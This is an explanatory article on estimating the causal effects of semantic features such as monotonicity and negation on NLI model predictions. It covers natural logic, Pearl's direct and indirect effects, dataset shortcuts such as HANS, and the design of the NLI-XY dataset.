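# Causal effect estimation for natural language inference: how semantic features drive entailment predictions

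## Entailment, monotonicity and the basic terms of causal inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Researchers use it to test how well a model handles meaning, usually by measuring the share of sentence pairs it labels correctly. This accuracy score does not show which features of the sentences produced the labels. A model may label a pair with a negated sentence correctly because it tracks how negation affects the inference, or because the word "not" happened to accompany that label in its training data. Causal effect estimation tries to separate these cases by experiment. Researchers change one feature, hold the rest as steady as they can, and record whether the predicted label changes.

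The usual version of the task has three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs by showing crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asking for three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise for these examples:

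| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

Entailment here is looser than logical proof, since the workers could draw on what they knew about the world. The correct answer for a pair is its gold label. In the roughly one-tenth of the corpus that Bowman and colleagues checked, the gold label was the one that at least three of five annotators chose. All five agreed on 58% of those pairs, and about 2% had no majority, so annotators sometimes disagree about the correct label even for ordinary text.

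An older version of the task has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. According to AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), it goes back to a series of public challenges that began in 2005, and the three-label version followed in 2008. A three-label dataset can be converted to two labels by merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment. This also removes one source of dispute. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same event and is neutral towards it if they do not, but the pair is a non-entailment either way. However, merging makes the labels unbalanced. On the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, a system that always answers "non-entailment" scores 66%, so a two-label accuracy of 70% is only four points better than giving the same answer every time.

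### Natural logic

Natural logic covers a family of sentence pairs whose gold labels can be derived by rule, which is not possible for most pairs. *Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) describes it as a logic that works directly on ordinary sentences, without translating them into formulas. Its proofs consist of small edits that broaden or narrow an expression, with conditions under which each edit preserves truth. Much everyday inference falls outside it, including temporal and causal reasoning and most paraphrase.

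Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, give a typical example. The premise "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" entails the hypothesis "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast", because raspberries are fruit. Without the negation, the direction of entailment reverses, so "I ate some raspberries" entails "I ate some fruit", but not vice versa.

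The premise and the hypothesis share a sentence frame with one slot in it, "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast". This frame is the context. The two terms that go into the slot, the first in the premise and the second in the hypothesis, are the word pair. A context behaves as a function *f*: it takes a term *x* and returns a sentence *f*(*x*). Terms have an order, written *x* ⊑ *y* when everything that is an *x* is also a *y*, so that raspberries ⊑ fruit. Sentences have an order too, written *f*(*x*) ⇒ *f*(*y*) when the first entails the second. Monotonicity describes what the function does to the order:

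- *f* is upward monotone if, for all *x* and *y*, *x* ⊑ *y* holds exactly when *f*(*x*) ⇒ *f*(*y*).
- *f* is downward monotone if, for all *x* and *y*, *x* ⊑ *y* holds exactly when *f*(*y*) ⇒ *f*(*x*).

Functions on numbers can also preserve or reverse order. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, compare 7 + *x*, which grows as *x* grows, with −*x*, which shrinks.

The words "exactly when" are stronger than the usual textbook wording, "if *x* ⊑ *y*, then". They come from the formal system in Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*. The weaker, one-way wording guarantees that certain inferences hold but leaves open whether others do. The two-way condition also specifies when an inference fails, which is needed to label a pair as a non-entailment.

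The only other fact needed to derive the gold label is the word-pair relation, which is whether the first term is narrower than the second, broader than it, or neither.

| Context | First term narrower (raspberries, fruit) | First term broader (fruit, raspberries) | Neither (computer, pomegranate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward ("I ate some ___") | Entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| Downward ("I did not eat any ___") | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |

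Neither feature determines the label alone. A model that uses only the word pair, and treats every context as upward, gets the upper row right but fails on two of the three cells below it. Terms may also be phrases, as in "brown sugar" and "sugar". Dropping a modifier usually gives a broader term, though MacCartney and Manning note exceptions such as "fake vaccine", which does not name a kind of vaccine.

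Some contexts are neither upward nor downward, and the table does not cover them. For example, what is true of most boats need not be true of most vehicles, or vice versa. "Exactly five ___" is another such context.

Many downward contexts contain no negative word, so "downward" is not a synonym for "negative". "Every ___ laughed" is downward because if every child laughed, every tall child laughed. The verb "doubt" also creates a downward context. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and Ducott (2009), in *Without a 'doubt'?*, observe that if we doubt an epidemic spread quickly, we also doubt that it spread quickly via fleas. Their algorithm for discovering such expressions found many that were missing from the handmade lists then in use, so a model could not rely on a short list of trigger words.

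Two negative expressions can also cancel each other. In an example from *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), "You can't live without fruit" does not entail "You can't live without strawberries", because a person who needs fruit may manage on apples. The reverse entailment holds, so the context is upward. "Without" reverses the order once and "can't" reverses it back. Icard and Moss give the general rule, which works like multiplying signs. Two reversals make an upward context, one reversal makes a downward one, and an operator that is neither upward nor downward leaves the result unclassified.

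A conditional can supply the second reversal in place of a negative word, as Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) note in *HELP*. "If you do not eat any raspberries, you will be hungry" entails "If you do not eat any fruit, you will be hungry", so the position of "raspberries" is upward even though the sentence has only one "not". The direction depends on which operators have the position in their scope, and it can differ between two positions in one sentence. In "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food", which Icard and Moss use, "keen sense of smell" is in the scope of both "no" and "without", so its position is upward, while "food" is in the scope of "no" alone, so its position is downward.

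This small part of NLI therefore suits causal experiments well. The gold label depends on exactly two features, researchers can vary each while holding the other fixed, and the rule gives the correct label for every new combination. Rozanova and her co-workers built the NLI-XY dataset this way.

### Causal terms

Statisticians and computer scientists developed the vocabulary of these experiments mostly for medicine and social science. A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows. As Feder, Keith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, an arrow from one variable to another means the first may affect the second. A missing arrow is the stronger claim because it rules out a direct influence.

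In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) uses the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill may act on the blood directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis. The causal diagram therefore has two paths from pill to thrombosis, a direct arrow and another that runs through pregnancy. Pregnancy is a mediator, a variable through which a cause exerts part of its effect.

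Now suppose that age influences both who takes the pill and who develops clots. Age is then a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. If younger women take the pill more often and have fewer clots anyway, a simple comparison of users with non-users will make the pill look safer than it is.

An intervention removes the problem by setting the variable from outside. Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting *X* to the value *x*, as distinct from observing that *X* has that value. As *Causality, mediation and time* illustrates, the do-operator deletes every arrow into *X* on the diagram and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If a coin toss decides who takes the pill, age no longer influences the choice, and any remaining difference in outcome comes from the pill or from chance.

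The total effect of the pill is the change in the outcome *Y* that the intervention produces through all routes together:

total effect = E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0)],

where E stands for the average and *X* = 1 for taking the pill. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through the mediator. To measure it, one intervenes on the mediator *Z* as well and holds it at some value *z*:

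controlled direct effect = E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1, *Z* = *z*)] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0, *Z* = *z*)].

An example with invented numbers shows that the direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Among women who are not pregnant, thrombosis affects 1 in 1,000 without the pill and 3 in 1,000 with it. Among pregnant women, the figures are 10 and 12. Without the pill 30% of women become pregnant, and with it none do. The direct effect is then 2 extra cases per 1,000, whether *Z* is fixed at pregnant or at not pregnant. The overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 per 1,000 without the pill and 3 with it, so the total effect is a reduction of 0.7 cases per 1,000. The total falls because preventing pregnancies lowers the rate by more than the pill's direct effect raises it.

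A total effect therefore doesn't show which route produced it, and a small one may result from two large effects that oppose each other. Pearl adds that the direct effect matters because it stays the same in a population with a different pregnancy rate, while the total effect would change. In NLI, the route matters because a change of context may alter the prediction through the context's monotonicity or merely through its wording. The studies of natural logic measure total and direct effects as the rates at which predictions change.

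Pearl also defines the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing only the pill while each woman keeps the pregnancy status she would have had without it. The mediator is therefore not fixed at one value for everyone. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the pill but giving each woman the pregnancy status she would have had with it. In the example, this lowers the rate from 3.7 to 1 per 1,000. These effects describe what each route contributes under ordinary conditions, but they are hard to measure in people because one would have to observe the same woman with and without the treatment.

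### A model as the subject of an experiment

That obstacle is general. Feder and colleagues call it, after the statistician Paul Holland, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Write *Y*(1) for a patient's outcome with the treatment and *Y*(0) for the same patient's outcome without it. A trial reveals one of the two and never both, so researchers compare averages over groups and need assumptions, or random assignment, to make the groups comparable. (This notation belongs to the potential-outcomes framework. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare it with causal diagrams and structural equations, and find that the three often lead to compatible conclusions.)

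A trained model is a much more convenient subject because its parameters are fixed. Researchers can give it one sentence pair, record the prediction, and then give it an altered pair. The first run doesn't influence the second if they run the model afresh each time. They can therefore observe both outcomes for the same model, and the difference is the effect of the alteration, so they don't need a control group. If the model picks its answers partly at random, they can average over repeated runs or compare the label probabilities.

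Making the altered input remains difficult. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that reads clinical notes and outputs a diagnosis. The hospital where a physician works influences the style of the note, and hospitals also differ in how often they see the condition, so style and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. To test whether the classifier relies on style, one would want to run it on the note that a physician at another hospital would have written about a patient with the same diagnosis. Running the classifier would be easy, but that note is not available.

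The breakfast sentence presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Deleting "not" to make the context upward monotone leaves "I did eat any fruit", which is ungrammatical. Changing "any" to "some" fixes the grammar, but then two words differ from the original, and either could account for a change in the prediction. The effect of the whole edit can be measured exactly, but attributing it to monotonicity requires a further argument.

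### Probes

Researchers can also look for a semantic feature inside the model. As a model processes a sentence pair, it computes internal representations, long lists of numbers that its last layer uses to predict the label. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature, such as context monotonicity, from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training data, the representations contain information about the feature.

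High probe accuracy can be misleading. In their probing study, Rozanova and colleagues point to experiments in which probes scored as well on random representations as on those of a trained model. A flexible enough probe can memorise the label for each input. Rozanova and colleagues therefore also trained their probes on a control task that gave each context an arbitrary label, the same wherever the context appeared. High accuracy on the real feature is informative only when the same kind of probe does badly on the control task.

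If a probe passes this check, the feature is present in the model, but the model's prediction may not depend on it. Researchers add the probe, and no part of the model uses its output. In a causal diagram, the sentence pair is a common cause of the encoded feature and the predicted label. The two can vary together without any arrow between them, just as pill-taking and thrombosis can vary together because of age. For example, a representation might preserve the information that "not" occurred in a sentence, which is enough for a probe to recover monotonicity in many datasets, while the last layer computes the label from the word pair alone.

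Probing detects whether a feature is present in a model, but only an intervention can show whether the feature influences the model's predictions. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) therefore presents effect estimates as a complement to probing. If researchers switch a context from upward to downward monotone and the gold label flips but the prediction stays the same, then the encoded monotonicity did not cause the change of label it should have, even if a probe can read it clearly.

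## Why the effect of a single semantic feature is hard to isolate in text

Intervening on a semantic feature requires two sentence pairs that differ in that feature and in nothing else that could affect the prediction. Ordinary text rarely contains two sentence pairs this closely matched. Features that determine the gold label tend to occur with features irrelevant to it, and editing the text to change one feature usually changes others.

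### Shortcuts in the training data

The corpus of Bowman and colleagues, usually called SNLI, contains the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for it, which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, use to illustrate a general problem:

| Hypothesis | Label |
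|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction |

A reader can guess these labels without seeing the premise. Workers often wrote an entailed sentence by making the caption vaguer, a neutral one by adding a purpose, and a contradiction by adding a negation. Their instructions may have encouraged this, since the sample answers for a caption about two dogs included the vague "animals outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick".

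Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, a later corpus that draws its premises from several genres, it scored 53.9% against 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their classifier did better than always choosing the most common label on six datasets, but no better on the other four.

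These results show that shortcuts exist, but a model that reads both sentences could ignore them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into pairs that their classifier had labelled correctly and pairs that it had mislabelled. Of three models that read both sentences, the best scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model relies on the shortcuts, although pairs without them may also be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy pairs does not solve the problem, because it can create new shortcuts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels.

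McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) took a more direct approach in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by building HANS, a test set in which a shortcut and the correct inference often give different answers. HANS targets three shortcuts, each of which predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis has a certain formal relation to the premise. The last column of the table shows how many MNLI training pairs support and contradict each shortcut.

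| Predict entailment if the hypothesis | Right | Wrong | For / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The judge called the lawyer → The lawyer called the judge | 2,158 / 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 / 72 |
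| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 |

HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer only on the half labelled entailment. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 84% on the MNLI test set after further training on MNLI. It scored between 95% and 99% on the HANS entailment pairs. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object had changed places. Crowd workers were about equally accurate on the two halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone does not explain BERT's low scores.

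Adding 30,000 pairs of the same types to the training data gave BERT almost perfect accuracy on HANS, but the improvement did not always extend to types missing from the added data. When McCoy and colleagues left out pairs whose passive premise entails the hypothesis, BERT labelled none of those pairs correctly. All the passives in the added data were then non-entailments, so BERT probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one that treats passives as non-entailments.

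*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that BERT still averaged only 52% accuracy on HANS over ten training runs, while GPT-4o scored 82% without any training on the task. The 2019 figures therefore describe an older kind of model.

Shortcuts in the data still affect how to interpret newer models' high scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all nouns from the input of eight large language models and reported the share of above-chance accuracy that remained. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 60% accuracy, where chance is 33%, keeps 47%. The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. The eighth, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%).

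Memorised test items could also explain the MNLI result, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some imitated the MNLI style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the seven models they tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because most of the new pairs had a single annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. However, every model scored at least 93% on intact cue-free pairs. The models can evidently draw the inference without these cues, but accuracy on MNLI cannot show whether they use the cues when they are present.

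For effect estimation, the crowd workers' writing habits are a confounder, since they tie negation to the label contradiction.

### Every edit changes the wording

Editing the sentences breaks the correlation in the data, but it brings a difficulty of its own. Suppose researchers want to know how negation affects the prediction for the third hypothesis about the bamboo sticks. As in the breakfast sentence, deleting "not" means that "any" must become "some", which gives "A woman is taking money for some of her sticks". That edit changes at least three things:

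| Feature | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Present | Absent |
| Cue for contradiction | The word "not" | None |
| Suggestion about the other sticks | None | She may be giving them away |

If the prediction moves from contradiction to entailment, any of the three may be responsible. The new gold label is also unclear. A reader who takes "selling" to include taking money may choose entailment, while one who notices that the woman is talking, or who understands "some" as "not all", may choose neutral.

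Writing "A woman is taking money for her sticks" avoids "some" but shortens the hypothesis from eleven words to eight, and length is also a cue in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even swapping subject and object, as HANS does, changes the word order, though it keeps every word. A model's only input is the text, so a change in meaning can affect its prediction only through a change in surface form.

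Writers can also express the same semantic feature in many ways. Feder and colleagues list consistency among the assumptions of causal inference. This assumption fails when a treatment has several versions with different effects and the researchers do not record which version each case received. If the treatment is negation, "not", "never" and "nobody" are versions of it. An experiment that uses only "not" measures the effect of inserting "not", so a general claim about negation requires an average over many wordings.

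Rozanova and colleagues accept that researchers often cannot change a target feature without also changing other surface variables. They separately measure how often predictions change when only the wording does, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of changes in meaning.

### Combinations of features that do not occur

Researchers could also leave the texts as they are and compare existing pairs statistically. Write *A* = 1 if a hypothesis contains a negation, *A* = 0 if it does not, and *X* for the other characteristics that they want to hold equal, such as topic and length. The comparison works only if hypotheses with and without negation both occur at every value of *X*:

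0 < P(*A* = 1 | *X* = *x*) < 1 for all *x*.

Estimating the effect of a semantic feature requires examples with and without that feature at each value of the confounders, such as hypothesis length. This condition is called overlap or positivity. If no three-word hypothesis in the data has a negation, for instance, the data give no estimate of the effect of negation at that length.

Since any part of a text might be a confounder, the safe choice seems to be to let *X* be the whole text. But the text of the sticks hypothesis includes "not", so *P*(*A* = 1 | *X* = *x*) is exactly 1, and for a hypothesis without negation it is 0. Overlap then fails everywhere. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, address this problem for questions such as whether polite emails get faster replies. They divide a text into three parts:

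- *X*<sub>A</sub> depends only on the attribute under study.
- *X*<sub>Z</sub> depends only on other matters, such as the topic.
- *X*<sub>A∧Z</sub> depends on both together.

In the sticks hypothesis, "not" would belong to *X*<sub>A</sub> and "money" to *X*<sub>Z</sub>. "Any" would belong to *X*<sub>A∧Z</sub>, because the writer needed it to express a quantity under a negation. Only *X*<sub>Z</sub> and *X*<sub>A∧Z</sub> can confound the comparison, so one may discard *X*<sub>A</sub>, and the attribute is then no longer certain from what remains. The quantity to estimate is a controlled direct effect, averaged over the texts that have the attribute:

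CDE = E<sub>A=1</sub>[ E(*Y* | *X*<sub>A∧Z</sub>, *X*<sub>Z</sub>, do(*A* = 1)) − E(*Y* | *X*<sub>A∧Z</sub>, *X*<sub>Z</sub>, do(*A* = 0)) ].

Nobody can mark the three parts in a real text, but the method does not require it. Let *Q*(*a*, *X*) be the expected outcome for text *X* when the attribute has value *a*. Gui and Veitch prove that adjusting for *Q*(0, *X*) and *Q*(1, *X*) is enough. They assume that readers always perceive the attribute the writer intended, that overlap holds for *X*<sub>A∧Z</sub> and *X*<sub>Z</sub>, and that *X*<sub>A</sub> affects the outcome only through the perceived attribute.

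In practice, they train a language model to predict both numbers. They then estimate *g*, the probability that a text has the attribute given its two numbers, and compute

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [ *A*(*Y* − *Q*<sub>0</sub>)/*p* − *g*(1 − *A*)(*Y* − *Q*<sub>0</sub>)/(*p*(1 − *g*)) ],

where *Q*<sub>0</sub> is the predicted outcome without the attribute and *p* is the share of texts that have it. The first term measures how far outcomes for texts with the attribute exceed the prediction for the same texts without it. The second corrects for errors in that prediction, using texts without the attribute and giving more weight to those that resemble the others.

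Gui and Veitch tested the method on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Across eight settings, the average absolute bias was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler estimator that used only the predicted outcomes. The new method's 95% confidence intervals were still too narrow, containing the true effect in only 57–87% of runs, but the simpler estimator's intervals contained it in at most 2%. On real consumer complaints, adjustment changed the estimated effect of politeness on the chance of a response within 15 days from −3.8 percentage points to +20. The true effect there is unknown.

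The assumptions fit an NLI model less well than they fit a human correspondent. A model may react to the word "not" independently of any representation of negation, which breaks the assumption about *X*<sub>A</sub>. The word "any" also makes a negation almost certain in a sentence like the one about the sticks, so overlap can nearly fail even after "not" is removed. Researchers can run an NLI model on any text they write, so they usually prefer to edit the text.

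No method can estimate some effects, because the text needed for the comparison cannot exist. A position is downward monotone only if an operator such as "not", "every" or "without" reverses the direction of entailment there, so the probability of a downward context in a sentence with no such operator is zero in any corpus. Researchers can compare upward and downward contexts that both contain operators, since two reversals cancel and leave a context upward, but they cannot measure the effect of downward monotonicity in sentences without operators.

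Other combinations of features are possible but hard to produce. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program rewrote MNLI pairs according to instructions. Asking for more overlap between the sentences did increase it, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had complete overlap and no entailment, the combination that makes half of HANS difficult. A set of edited pairs may therefore lack the cases needed to distinguish a shortcut from inference.

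### Features that nobody has listed

In the restricted examples of natural logic, monotonicity and the word-pair relation determine the gold label. No such simple rule covers the first hypothesis about the loading dock, "There are at least three people on a loading dock". To infer it, a reader has to count a woman and two men as three people, understand "at least" and assume that the woman is on the dock too. Changing "two men" to "one man" changes the count and removes the entailment. For most pairs, there is no rule for determining which quantities of this kind matter.

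To measure a direct effect, researchers must know which other paths to hold fixed. Rozanova and colleagues note that it can be hard to identify every intermediate feature that guides an inference. The HANS templates suggest that a full list would be long, even though they cover only hypotheses made from the words of the premise. "The president remembered that the actors performed" entails that the actors performed, but replacing "remembered" with "said" removes the entailment. "Because" and "unless" differ in a similar way, as do "certainly" and "probably".

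Some of the relevant information may not be in the sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also gave six models yes/no questions about biomedicine and withheld the passages that contained the evidence. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had learned the facts in training. A causal diagram with variables only for the passage and the question would omit the effect of those learned facts on the answer.

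### Labels that people dispute

Robustness experiments require edits that leave the gold label unchanged, but for many pairs, people disagree on the label even before the edit. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) gives the example of the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" with the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

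Such disagreement doesn't simply mean that annotators are guessing. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators to relabel 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral, explain each choice and rate their confidence in it. All five agreed on only 105 pairs, and the new majority label was entailment on 31. Mean confidence on a six-point scale was 5.4 for the unanimous pairs and still 4.7 for those where the panel split three to two. The proportion of disputed pairs may differ across SNLI as a whole, since the researchers chose neutral pairs to suit a comparison with photographs.

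Leaving out negation and quantifiers probably would not avoid the problem. Choi examined 3,113 pairs with 100 labels each and found that such formal features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. The pairs came from a collection selected for low agreement, so the figure may differ elsewhere. The problem also arises in the tourist example, which contains neither a negation nor a word that reverses monotonicity.

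Disagreement among readers can make an edit appear to change the gold label when it has no effect. Suppose 60% of readers would call a pair an entailment and 40% a non-entailment. A panel of five then returns a majority for non-entailment 32% of the time. If one panel labels the original pair and another labels an edited version that no reader would judge differently, their majorities will differ 43% of the time, and the gold label will appear to have changed. Researchers would then expect the prediction to change as well, and would count a model that correctly kept its answer as insensitive.

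Deriving labels from a rule removes this variation, although ordinary readers may not follow the rule. On a sample of HANS, three linguists agreed with the official labels 97% of the time on average, while crowd workers agreed 76% of the time. An effect measured against a rule therefore shows whether a model follows the rule, not whether it responds as most people would.

### Restricted language or approximate counterfactuals

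Estimating the effect of a semantic feature therefore requires a trade-off. Rozanova and colleagues restrict the language until they can draw the causal diagram and derive every gold label by rule, so their estimates apply only to a narrow range of inferences. For example, a model that handles "I do not have any sugar" correctly may still fail on an inference that requires counting the people on a loading dock.

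Some researchers keep natural text and either ask people or language models to write altered versions, or adjust statistically for the rest of the text. They can then study the kind of sentences that models are given in practice, but their counterfactuals are approximate. The altered text may differ from the original in unintended ways, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences too.

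## A causal diagram and labelled sentence pairs for one kind of inference

In the sentence pairs that Rozanova and colleagues study, the gold label depends only on monotonicity and the word-pair relation, so a causal diagram can show every legitimate influence on that label.

The design comes from research on arithmetic. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) studied how language models solve word problems. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the model has to work out how many he will have. The text without the numbers is a template, which determines the operation (addition). The operation and the numbers together determine the answer, 25. In NLI, the context corresponds to the template, monotonicity to the operation, and the word pair to the numbers. The match is not exact, because numbers enter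 a calculation directly, while a word pair affects the gold label only through the relation between its terms. The NLI diagram therefore needs an extra variable for that relation.

### The correct reasoning

The first diagram describes how the gold label arises:

*C* → *M* → *G* ← *R* ← *W*

Take the premise "I do not have any sugar" and the hypothesis "I do not have any brown sugar". The variables have these values:

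| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| *C*, context | "I do not have any ___" |
| *M*, monotonicity of the context | Downward |
| *W*, word pair | (sugar, brown sugar) |
| *R*, word-pair relation | First term broader |
| *G*, gold label | Entailment |

The diagram has no arrow from *W* to *M*, because the words in the slot do not alter the context's monotonicity, and none from *C* to *R*, because sugar includes brown sugar whatever the sentence. It also has no direct arrow from *C* to *G*, so swapping one downward context for another does not change the gold label. For example, replacing "I do not have any ___" with "He has no interest in ___" must leave the label at entailment.

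Rozanova and colleagues describe the diagram as coarse. It has a single variable for monotonicity, although determining monotonicity can take several steps, such as finding the operators, deciding which of them have the slot in their scope and counting the reversals. If a model gets monotonicity wrong, the diagram can't show which step failed. The diagram is also a standard for judging models, not a theory of human psychology. Stolfo and colleagues say they do not claim to know how people solve the arithmetic problems.

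### What a model might do instead

The second diagram adds the model's prediction *Y* and two variables for surface form. *S* is the wording of the context apart from its monotonicity, and *T* is the wording of the word pair apart from its relation. The context now has arrows to *M* and *S*, and the word pair has arrows to *R* and *T*. Five arrows lead into *Y*, but the prediction should depend directly only on *G*.

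| Arrow | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *G* → *Y* | Combining monotonicity and the relation correctly | Answering "entailment" when the context is downward and the first term is broader |
| *M* → *Y* | Using monotonicity without the relation | Answering "non-entailment" for every downward context |
| *R* → *Y* | Using the relation without monotonicity | Answering "entailment" whenever the first term is narrower |
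| *S* → *Y* | Reacting to the wording of the context | Answering "non-entailment" whenever the context contains "not" |
| *T* → *Y* | Reacting to particular words in the pair | Answering "entailment" when the second term often occurred in entailed hypotheses during training |

The shortcuts from *M* and from *S* often give the same answer, because many downward contexts contain "not". They differ on "Every ___ laughed", which is a downward context with no negative word. In the 2023 version of the study, Rozanova and colleagues suspect that models that ignore monotonicity follow the shortcut from *R*.

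The 2023 version uses *S*<sub>C</sub> and *S*<sub>W</sub> for the two surface forms and includes arrows directly from *C* and *W* to the prediction. These arrows add little because the surface forms already represent everything about the text except the semantic features. The 2024 version omits the arrows.

*M* and *S* are separate variables in the diagram, but as with the breakfast sentence, no edit changes *M* without also changing *S*. Stolfo and colleagues had the same difficulty with arithmetic. By replacing a template, they could change both the operation and the wording, or only the wording, but never the operation alone.

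### The arrow from the gold label

The arrow from *G* to *Y* is false if it has the usual meaning in causal diagrams, that setting *G* from outside would change *Y*. The gold label is an entry in a dataset, and the model's only input is the two sentences. If someone changed the entry from entailment to non-entailment, the model would give the same answer.

The arrow comes from the arithmetic diagram, where Stolfo and colleagues explain that a model that has learned the correct mechanism should be sensitive to any change in the correct answer. It is therefore more sensible to read the arrow as a computation inside the model. The model derives monotonicity and the word-pair relation from the text, combines them by the rule that also fixes the gold label, and gets a value that agrees with *G*. The arrows from *M* and *R* to the prediction need a similar reading, because a context is downward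 regardless of how the model represents it, and only the representation, which may be wrong, can influence the prediction.

Even on this reading, the arrow from *G* adds less than it seems to, because a causal diagram shows which variables affect the prediction but not how they combine. If a model has simply memorised the right answer for each of the six combinations of monotonicity and relation, the arrows from *M* and *R* to *Y* already describe it fully, and the arrow from *G* is unnecessary. The wanted influence of monotonicity differs from the unwanted one in the rule by which the model combines monotonicity with the relation, which the diagram does not show. Comparing predictions across the six combinations can reveal whether a model follows the rule, but not whether it computes monotonicity as a separate step.

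Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, use a diagram for negation that avoids the difficulty. Each of its intermediate variables is something a model could compute from the text, and the last one is the model's own answer. The researchers can then look for those variables in the model's internal states.

### Building NLI-XY

NLI-XY provides the sentence pairs with known values of *M*, *R* and *G* that researchers need to use the larger diagram. Its contexts come from two earlier datasets made to fill a gap in ordinary NLI data. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, found only 77 downward inferences among the roughly 392,000 pairs in the MNLI training set. One reason may be that people seldom draw such conclusions unprompted. "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes",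 but it would be strange to conclude the second sentence unless somebody had already mentioned the cat.

The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) is the smaller of the two, with 5,382 pairs. To make most of them, Yanaka and colleagues took sentences from an existing corpus, used software to mark phrases in upward or downward positions, and asked crowd workers to replace one phrase with something more specific. They labelled each pair using the monotonicity rule. Three workers then judged each of the 15,339 resulting pairs, and Yanaka and colleagues kept only the 3,354 (22%) on which all three agreed with the rule. They created more pairs by swapping premise and hypothesis where possible, which brought the total to 4,068. The other 1,314 pairs came from linguistics publications and older test sets.

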